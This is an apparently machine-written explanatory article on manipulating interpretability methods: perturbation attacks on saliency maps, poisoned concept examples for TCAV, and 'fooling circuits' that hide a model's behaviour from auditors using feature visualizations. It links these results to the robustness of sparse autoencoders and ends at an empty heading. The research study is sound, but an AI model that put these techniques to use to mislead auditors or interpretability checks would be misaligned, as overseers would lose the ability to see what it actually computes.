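# Manipulated saliency maps, concept vectors and feature visualizations, and what they teach about sparse dictionaries

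## Four ways to interpret a network, and what counts as manipulating them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before it. An image classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A language model outputs one score for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until these outputs are good. Nobody can tell from the weights alone why a particular photograph was classified as "zebra".

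Interpretability research tries to explain why a network produces its output in a form that a person can check. Saliency maps, concept activation vectors and feature visualizations came out of work on image classifiers. Sparse autoencoders are newer, and researchers use them mostly on language models. Each method summarizes a computation too large to follow as a heatmap, a single number, a picture or a short label. The summary can change while the network's behavior stays much the same, and since 2017 researchers have built many cases in which this happens.

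### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each element of one input, such as a pixel, a score for how much it matters to one prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is plainly the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For a class score $S_c$ and a pixel $x_i$ the map is

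$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A single backward pass through the network yields the whole map, which is one reason for the method's popularity.

The gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to each input, not how much each input contributed to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if an investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. The method known as gradient times input calculates these contributions by multiplying each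 gradient by its input, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient ranks the investments by the return on the next dollar, while gradient times input ranks them by how much of the final capital they produced.

Flat regions cause a different difficulty. Take the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so both gradient and gradient times input give $x$ no importance at all, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, answered with integrated gradients. They average the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for photographs, a black image) to the real input $x$, then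 multiply by the distance travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives $x$ a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness constrains only the total, which can be divided among thousands of pixels in many ways.

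### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activation space that separates examples of a concept from other examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs so that analysts could ask about concepts people use, such as stripes, rather than individual pixels. To find a CAV, an analyst collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and non-concept examples, usually random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

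The next step is to measure what that direction does to a class. For an input $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, Kim and colleagues take the gradient of the class score with respect to those activations and project it onto the CAV, $v_C$. The result, $S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$, is positive if a small step in the direction of the concept would raise the score $h_k$ of class $k$. The TCAV score (the T stands for testing) is the share of the class's inputs for which this holds:

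$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If a step toward "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each change, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. Some studies use the average size of the effect instead.

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This filters out noise, but not a concept set that consistently represents something else, because the same bias recurs at every retraining. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest because the CAV reflected what the CEO photographs had in common, probably suits and ties. They present this as a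 useful way to find bias in the examples, but it also means that the choice of examples determines much of what a CAV represents.

### Feature visualization

A saliency map concerns one input. A feature visualization concerns one unit of the network, or one direction in its activation space, and consists of a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible. The technique goes back to Erhan and colleagues in 2009; Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of a large image classifier. It resembles training turned around, with the weights held still while the pixels move. The procedure begins with a blank or random image, computes the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a little way along that gradient, and repeats. For a class score the target is

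$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where the second term holds down extreme pixel values. For a unit that responds to feathers, the result ought to be an image full of feathery texture.

An older and simpler alternative is to search a dataset for the top-activating examples, the real inputs that activate the unit most. The optimized image better isolates what drives the unit, because a photograph also contains unrelated content. But nothing in the formula keeps the optimized image natural, and it is usually off-distribution, unlike the data used to train or test the model. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) observes that it also usually produces far larger activations than any natural image. The method therefore describes a unit by its response to an input that it would not normally receive in use.

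Researchers also use one of these methods to check another. Kim and colleagues optimized images to match their CAVs for knitted texture and corgis, and took the recognizable results as a sign that the vectors represented the intended concepts. This check depends on the visualizations being reliable.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model are poor units of meaning, because many of them activate in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions overlapping. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions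 from a large learned dictionary. The language model itself stays frozen. For an activation vector $h$, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its value is the weight of one dictionary direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, in the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training aims to keep $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and, by methods that vary, to keep almost all entries of $z$ at zero. Dictionaries can be very large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

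The function $\sigma$ determines which latents stay active, and three choices are common. Suppose the encoder produces the raw values 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.0 for four latents. ReLU removes only the negative one. JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought to SAEs, also removes everything below a learned threshold $\theta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the values 3.0 and 1.2 remain. The aim is to drop weak false positives without shrinking the true activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values whatever their size, so with $k=1$ only 3.0 remains. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) points out that latents depend on one another under TopK. A latent can therefore drop out of a TopK code because another latent grew, whereas JumpReLU treats each latent separately.

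An SAE finds directions but doesn't label them. In the automated procedure that Cunningham and colleagues use, a language model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a short description, and then tries to predict the latent's activations on other passages from that description alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One latent in their dictionary activates almost only on apostrophes, and removing it from the model's activations mainly makes the model less likely to predict a following "s", as one would hope. Other latents get worse labels, such as "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11.

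A high score can overstate how accurate a label is. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still scored well. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis about a latent's behaviour, and counts a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. A label has stronger support if it holds on near misses, which are inputs where it predicts that the latent stays inactive but a less precise label predicts that it activates.

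### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means that an interpretation changes a great deal while the behaviour it should explain stays nearly fixed. If someone paints the cat out of a photograph and the saliency map moves elsewhere, nothing is wrong with the map. If nobody can see a difference between two photographs, the network labels both "cat", and the map has moved from the cat to the curtains, then at least one of the maps is a poor guide to the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, who ran the first such attacks on saliency maps, wrote the idea as an optimization problem. For an interpretation $I(x)$ and a small change $\delta$ to the input:

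$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted label}$$

Here $D$ measures how different the two interpretations are, and the first constraint forbids any pixel to move by more than $\epsilon$.

An ordinary adversarial example is also a barely visible change to an input, but it is meant to change the prediction rather than the interpretation, for instance from "malignant" to "benign". A second look may reveal that the label is wrong. A manipulated interpretation accompanies a correct label, which Ghorbani and colleagues suggest could make it especially hard to detect.

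Studies differ in how strictly they interpret "nearly fixed". Ghorbani and colleagues hold only the predicted label constant, so a classifier's confidence could fall from 99% to 51% and still meet the condition. Geirhos and colleagues require the same behaviour on relevant test data, but the network may behave differently on other inputs. For SAEs, the natural standard is that the language model's own activations stay nearly fixed, since the dictionary is meant to describe them. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) accordingly report whether the base model's activations moved along with the latents in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. A looser standard makes it easier to object that the interpretation changed because the model's computation did.

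A manipulation may also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted manipulation only changes the true interpretation. For example, one of Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, regardless of where the importance goes instead. A targeted manipulation produces a false interpretation that the attacker chose. It might concentrate importance in a particular region or, in Li and colleagues' version for SAEs, produce a set of active latents resembling that of an unrelated text. Targeted manipulation is harder, but more useful for deceiving someone. A successful untargeted manipulation shows that an interpretation is unstable, but a reader who sees a map scattered into noise may simply discard it.

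### What an attacker controls, and who is misled

In an input perturbation, the attacker changes the image or text but not the model. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who uses a saliency map to see which part of a pathology image led a classifier to call it malignant. If a perturbation moves the highlighted region, the diagnosis stays correct but the clinician may biopsy the wrong place. Bias in the measuring equipment could also perturb the image without an attacker. A deliberate attack of this kind requires the model's gradients as well as the image, because the attacker uses them to compute the perturbation.

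An attacker can also manipulate a CAV through its concept examples. This misleads an analyst who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a concept such as stripes or gender. The analyst may well have taken the examples from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues, for instance, ran experiments with about 30 images per concept from a search engine. Someone who can slip altered images into such a small set can change the TCAV score, as later experiments have done. This attack doesn't alter the model or the inputs it classifies, so the model's behaviour stays exactly the same.

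The last possibility is that the manipulator controls the model. A model edit changes the weights or the architecture but not the inputs, and the developer is the most obvious suspect. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, or another outside auditor, who inspects it with feature visualizations. Their fooling circuit, a handful of added units, makes a unit's visualization show whatever the developer likes while the unit responds to natural images as before. They concede that the scenario may rarely be plausible and offer the circuit mainly as a proof of concept, but an audit is where a model's supplier has the most reason to deceive whoever interprets it. Li and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier work, call such a setting adversarial, as opposed to a cooperative one, where both sides want the explanation to be true.

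Most of these experiments used image classifiers, but people cite them as precedent for language-model dictionaries because the methods are similar. An SAE latent, like a CAV, is a direction in activation space, and researchers usually name it from the inputs that activate it most, much as they interpret a unit from its visualization. However, text changes by whole tokens rather than by slight shifts in pixel values, and an SAE learns its directions without human-chosen examples of a concept. The image results are therefore a reason to run the same kinds of test on SAEs, but they don't establish what those tests will find.

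## Experiments that change a saliency map by perturbing the image

Ghorbani and colleagues posted their experiments in 2017 and published them at the AAAI conference in 2019. They used a pre-trained SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier from 2016, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. For each photograph, they tried to solve the optimization problem given earlier, keeping the label fixed and changing no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Their illustrations use an $\epsilon$ of 8, about 3% of the pixel range of 0 to 255, and the altered photographs look the same as the originals.

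### Three attacks on one map

The search repeats one step 300 times. It computes how a slight change to each pixel would alter the map, shifts every pixel by half a unit in the direction that alters it more, and cuts back any pixel that has gone past $\epsilon$. In symbols,

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x_t, x^{p-1})\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the original photograph, $\alpha$ is the step size and $D$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to increase. Out of the 300 images that this produces, the algorithm returns the one with the largest $D$ among those that kept the original label.

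The attacks differ only in $D$. Ghorbani and colleagues first rescale each map's scores $I(x)_i$ to add up to 1, so importance removed from one place must reappear elsewhere. Their top-k attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that originally scored highest. The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as possible from its original position. The targeted attack raises the total score, $\sum_{i \in A} I(x)_i$, inside a region $A$ chosen in advance. In one example, SqueezeNet labelled a photograph "trailer truck" both before and after the attack, but the focus of the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

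They ran these attacks on three kinds of map: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They measured how much a map changed in two ways. The top-1,000 intersection counts how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remain in the top 1,000 after the attack. A classifier of this type usually takes an image of about 50,000 pixels, so these are roughly the top 2%. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels, and equals 1 if the order is unchanged and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

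The top-k and mass-center attacks did about equally well by both measures, and both changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the classifier's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but the attacks still worked on it to some extent. They also had less effect on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. There are no averages for the targeted attack because each photograph needs its own target region, so the evidence for it consists of examples like the truck.

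### How much noise changes by itself

Random noise, without any attack, can displace most of a saliency map's top-ranked pixels, which matters to anyone who relies on exactly which pixels those are. As a baseline for their attacks, Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel's value by $\epsilon$ at random. At $\epsilon = 8$, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three kinds of map. The maps before and after still agree far more than chance would explain, since two random selections of 1,000 pixels out of 50,000 would share about 20, or 2%.

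A map's fragility is how much it changes under a perturbation that nobody designed, such as random noise, and an attack's strength is how much more the map changes when the attacker searches for a perturbation. If the overlap falls to, say, 10% after an attack, crediting the whole fall to the attacker overstates the attack, since noise alone would have taken the overlap below 30%.

How much more an attack changes a saliency map than random noise does depends on the measure. If a map highlights scattered pixels on a dog's ear and noise shifts each of them one place to the left, the heatmap looks the same to a person, but the highlighted pixels may no longer overlap with the original ones at all. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) criticizes top-k intersection for penalizing small local shifts so heavily that random perturbations look like strong attacks. Results in an appendix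 by Ghorbani and colleagues, who measured how far the center of mass moved, support the same conclusion. Noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, while the mass-center attack displaced it, and this measure matched their impression of visible change better than the other two measures did.

Noise alone can scramble the ranking of individual pixels, but moving the highlighted region required searching for a perturbation. Real camera noise is probably weaker than the noise baseline, because the baseline changes every pixel by the full amount allowed.

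### Attacking the choice of training images

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by pointing to training images instead of pixels. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more during training. For a training image $z_i$ and a test image $z_t$ it is

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

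The two gradients measure how the loss $L$ on each image changes with the model's weights $\theta$, and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Only the first factor depends on the test image, so the attack needs only a single step along the sign of a gradient to lower the influence of chosen training images.

The experiment retrained only the last layer of an Inception v3 network, using 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, and the network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. The attack perturbed each of 200 test images to lower the influence of its three most influential training images. At $\epsilon = 8$, on average only 2 of the top 5 training images stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8, even at an $\epsilon$ of about 10, so the gap between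 noise and attack is much clearer here than in the pixel rankings. In one case, the network became more confident in the correct label for a sunflower, while the training images offered as the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

### Choosing the whole map

Two years later, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) pursued the harder goal of perturbing an image so that its entire saliency map matched one chosen in advance, pixel by pixel. Their best-known example is a photograph whose map spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

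Let $h(x)$ be the map, $g(x)$ the network's output and $h^t$ the target map. The attacker looks for an image $x_{adv}$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term falls as the map approaches the target. The second penalizes any change in the output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Unlike the 2017 attacks, this loss sets no fixed limit on how much a pixel's value may change. Dombrowski and colleagues start from the original image and afterwards check how similar the result is to it.

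Minimizing this loss runs into a technical obstacle. A gradient map is already a derivative of the network, so to learn how the map responds to a pixel the attacker has to differentiate a second time. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and the second derivative of a straight line is zero. The attacker would get no indication of which way to move. Both teams got around this by replacing ReLU during the search with softplus, a curve that rounds off the corner:

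$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the bend tighter. At $x = 0$, where ReLU gives exactly 0, softplus gives 0.069 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.0069 for $\beta = 100$. In most searches, Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 as the search progressed. They used softplus only to find the perturbation, then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, which was the target of the attack.

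They tried six explanation methods on VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, using 100 images for each method. Three were the gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients. The fourth, guided backpropagation, is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. Pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before propagating backwards. In each run, they drew two random ImageNet photographs, used the map of one as the target, and perturbed the other for 500 to 1,500 steps, depending on the method.

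They compared the manipulated map with its target, and the perturbed photograph with the original, using mean squared error, Pearson correlation, and structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows. By all three measures, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets and the photographs stayed close to the originals. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. The gradient attack gave similar results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

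Dombrowski and colleagues describe the 2017 perturbations as untargeted, which overlooks the truck image, where the perturbation moved importance onto the cloud. Their own attack still adds a good deal, because it controls the whole map instead of only pushing importance into a region, and can even copy the map of a quite different photograph. The stricter condition on the output also weakens the objection that the map changed because the prediction did. Noise can't explain the result either, since it could scramble a ranking but would not produce a map showing a cat or a written sentence.

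The experiment shows that such perturbations exist for randomly drawn pairs of photographs. It doesn't measure how often similar perturbations occur in use, because every image came from a search with full access to the network's gradients. The noise baseline comes closer to that question, but it tests only unstructured changes. Dombrowski and colleagues checked the similarity with their three measures and by eye. No one tested whether a false map would change a clinician's or an auditor's decision, so the claim that people would be misled is a reasonable guess.

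The attacks also worked when others repeated them. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) ran the top-k attack and the 2019 attack on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Maps averaged over many noisy copies of the image were more robust than plain gradient maps or integrated gradients on most measures.

### Transformers and newer explanation methods

The networks in these experiments all date from 2012 to 2017 and are convolutional, meaning they are built from small filters that slide across the image. Many later image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them at each layer. There is less evidence about vision transformers, and some of it is weak.

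*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) provides the most useful comparison because it attacks a convolutional network and a transformer in the same way and also tests noise. The attacker needs only the model's predictions and saliency maps, not its weights, and changes the image once instead of hundreds of times. If the classifier's second choice for a photograph of a dog is "cat", the attacker finds the cat photograph that the classifier is most confident about, computes its saliency map, and faintly blends the cat photograph's most important pixels into the dog photograph. At a blending weight of 0.03, each altered pixel value is 97% from the dog photograph and 3% from the cat photograph.

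Pesce and colleagues report the summed absolute difference between the two maps as a percentage of the original map. The table gives their figures at that weight for gradient saliency maps and for DeepLIFT SHAP, a successor to DeepLIFT that averages over many reference images.

| Map, and share of the cat's positive-scoring values blended in | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
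|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, 1% | 24.9% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Saliency map, 10% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |

On ResNet-18, the attack changes the maps only slightly more than noise does, and for DeepLIFT SHAP at the smallest perturbation level, noise changes them more. On the transformer (ViT-B16), the attack changes the maps at least twice as much as noise does in every row. For saliency maps at 10%, the attack has almost the same effect on both networks, while noise has much less effect on the transformer. These results suggest that the transformer's saliency maps are less sensitive to noise than ResNet-18's but no harder to attack. In the row for saliency maps at 10%, the mean change in the predicted class's confidence was about one percentage point or less.

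The attacked images differ somewhat more from the originals than the noisy ones do, so part of the attack's advantage over noise may come from the larger perturbation. The percentage, as defined, also rises if every value in a map doubles, even though no pixel has gained importance relative to another.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked a heatmap for CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space and labels an image with the text whose vector is closest. The heatmap shows how similar each patch of the image is to a given text, and is computed without gradients. The attack perturbs the image to make patches more similar to an unrelated text, such as "ground", while keeping the image's label, such as "bench".

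They conclude that explanations can be manipulated arbitrarily, but the changes they measured are more modest. They measured the overlap between the top patches before and after by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.87 across three CLIP transformers and three datasets. If the two sets are the same size, this means 62% to 93% of the top patches stayed the same.

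It is also hard to tell how much of even this change is due to the attack. Babadi and Karimipour compare it with standard adversarial attacks on the label, not with random noise. When they removed the main term for moving the heatmap, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the heatmap changed more without the term, though they interpret the result the opposite way. Their evidence that the prediction held is also weaker than it looks. They report that no probability moved by more than 0.004, but in their own comparison the standard attacks flipped the label while moving no probability by more than about 0.006.

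*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of heatmap, including the recent Attribution Rollout, on images perturbed by up to 8/255. It broadly confirmed an earlier claim that heatmaps become steadier when noise is added to an image and then removed with a second model. But the perturbation was a standard attack on the predicted label. If the label changes, the map should change too, so the experiment can't isolate a misleading map. The 2019 result reproduced a whole map chosen in advance while the output stayed fixed, and none of these three studies repeats that on a transformer.

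Researchers also dispute what these attacks measure. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the attacks expose a weakness of the network, not of the explanation method, because two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. In one of their examples, slight random noise led the classifier to mislabel about half of the noisy copies. Ghorbani and colleagues had conceded much of this, noting that a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, and that the sharp change between the two maps comes from the network.

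Kiourti and colleagues therefore generate neighbouring images that keep the score of the predicted class within a set distance of the original, and measure how much the maps vary across them. They tested small convolutional networks and VGG-16, each in a well-trained and a poorly trained version. The explanation methods ranked in the same order for both versions under their measure, but not under an older one. Integrated gradients, the hardest method to attack in 2017, was one of the less robust methods in these tests. Yet it did well on fidelity, which tests whether removing the pixels with high scores changes the output. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the second most robust but had the lowest fidelity, so a stable map can still be wrong about which pixels matter.

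However, their own condition is looser than it sounds. Their examples let the class score change by up to 5, which is enough to change the odds between two classes by a factor of almost 150 if the other score stays the same. Whether the network or the method is at fault also makes little difference to the clinician with the biopsy needle, because the highlighted region has moved either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If the network is at fault, the natural remedy is to train it differently. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) attempts this without the penalty terms that earlier work added, because those scale poorly.

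## Why gradients are fragile: dimension and curvature

A perturbation too small to see can rearrange a gradient map because the gradient can differ greatly between two nearly identical images. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the large number of pixels in an image combined with the network's non-linearity, while Dombrowski and colleagues attribute it to how sharply the network's output surface bends. Both arguments start from how quickly the gradient changes.

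### Dimension

For a score $S$ and a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how fast the gradient at pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. A linear model, $S = w \cdot x$, has the gradient $w$ at every input, so its Hessian is zero and no perturbation can alter its gradient map. Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the input, so their maps do change with the image even in a linear model, but only in proportion to the change in each pixel.

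The simplest model that an attacker can affect applies a curve $g$, such as a sigmoid, to the weighted sum: $S = g(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and a perturbation changes every pixel's score by the same relative amount:

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\;(w \cdot \delta)$$

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fraction doesn't grow with the number of pixels, because preprocessing and weight decay keep the lengths of $x$ and $w$ roughly fixed. But $w \cdot \delta$ can grow. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and $d$ equal entries, each $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the attacker raises every pixel by $\epsilon$, each pixel adds $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ to the weighted sum, and together they add

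$$w \cdot \delta = d \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

If some weights are negative, the attacker lowers those pixels instead, so the perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The total is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. Equal weights are the worst case. If all the weight is on one pixel, the total is $\epsilon$, however large the image is.

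A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, the worst-case perturbation shifts the weighted sum by about 12. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the shift is about 1.7. Ghorbani and colleagues cite the weaker effect of their attacks on CIFAR-10 as support for this argument, although they also used a different network there. Random noise typically shifts the sum by only about $\epsilon$ at any image size, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Dimension therefore explains why a perturbation found by search has more effect than noise, but it is a weaker explanation of how noise alone displaced most of the top-ranked pixels.

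However, this one-unit model is too simple to reproduce the attacks. Every saliency score changes by the same percentage, so the map keeps its pattern, and rescaling the scores to add up to 1 removes the change entirely. The perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ also changes the unit's output the most, so an attacker could hardly keep the prediction fixed.

A second hidden unit removes both limitations. Say that one unit has its weights on a dog's ear and another has them on the grass. The gradient is

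$$v_1\, g'(w_1 \cdot x)\, w_1 + v_2\, g'(w_2 \cdot x)\, w_2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the weights of the two units in the output. A perturbation along $w_1$ changes the first term and leaves the second alone, so importance moves between the ear and the grass. Ghorbani and colleagues show that if the units' weight vectors are perpendicular, the direction that changes the map most is the weight vector of a single unit. The direction that changes the score most is generally a mixture of all of them. They also measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe them as orthogonal. If they are, a small step that changes the map as fast as possible leaves the score almost where it was.

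### Curvature

The gradient of a ReLU network changes only at the kinks where two linear pieces meet, and there it jumps. The second derivatives are zero everywhere else, so $H\delta$ predicts no change in the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus and retrained the network before measuring those angles. Dombrowski and colleagues account for the jumps by treating a kink as an infinitely sharp bend.

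Their argument starts from the constraint that the attacker must keep the output at some value $c$. The perturbed image must therefore lie on the surface of all inputs with that output, $\{x : g(x) = c\}$. If the input has only two dimensions, this surface is a curve, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to it. Someone who walks along the contour stays at the same altitude, but the uphill direction turns as the contour bends, and where the bend is tight, a few steps can turn it by 90 degrees.

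The same holds with $d$ inputs, where the surface has $d-1$ dimensions. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface at every point, and dividing it by its length gives the unit normal vector, $n(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$. The principal curvatures are the rates at which this vector turns as a point moves along the surface in each of $d-1$ perpendicular directions. On a sphere of radius 10 they all equal 0.1, so a step of length 1 turns the normal by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

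Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues turns this into a bound. If $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs on the same surface and $h = n$ is the normalized gradient map, then

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest absolute principal curvature in the neighbourhood, and $d_g$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface. $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

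The first inequality multiplies the fastest possible rate of turning by the distance travelled. The second comes from differentiating the network twice. The slope of softplus lies between 0 and 1, but it can change at a rate of up to $\beta/4$, so the Hessian contains a factor of $\beta$ along with products of the layers' weights. Dividing the Hessian by the length of the gradient gives the curvatures. A very short gradient would make the bound useless, so the theorem requires the gradient to have a length of at least $c > 0$ throughout the neighbourhood. It also requires the network to use softplus instead of ReLU, and the part of the surface inside the neighbourhood to be connected.

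The theorem covers only the normalized gradient. Normalizing loses little information, since it doesn't change any pixel's importance relative to another's. The proof doesn't extend to integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, but Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for these methods because their attacks and defences worked on them too.

It is also only an upper bound. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the bound is uninformative once $\beta C d_g$ exceeds 2. In a network with sixteen layers, a product of weight norms may well be large enough for that. Ghorbani and colleagues derived a similar bound from the weight matrices and remarked that such bounds are rarely tight in practice. As $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound goes to infinity. This allows fragile maps but doesn't prove that they exist; the evidence for that comes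 from the attacks.

Two images with very similar pixel values can still be far apart in geodesic distance, which is measured along the surface, just as two cars on either side of a hairpin bend are far apart by road. Over such a distance, even moderate curvature allows a large change in the saliency map. It is a separate question whether anything comparable happens to SAE latents, which are activations rather than gradients.

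### A kink with two inputs

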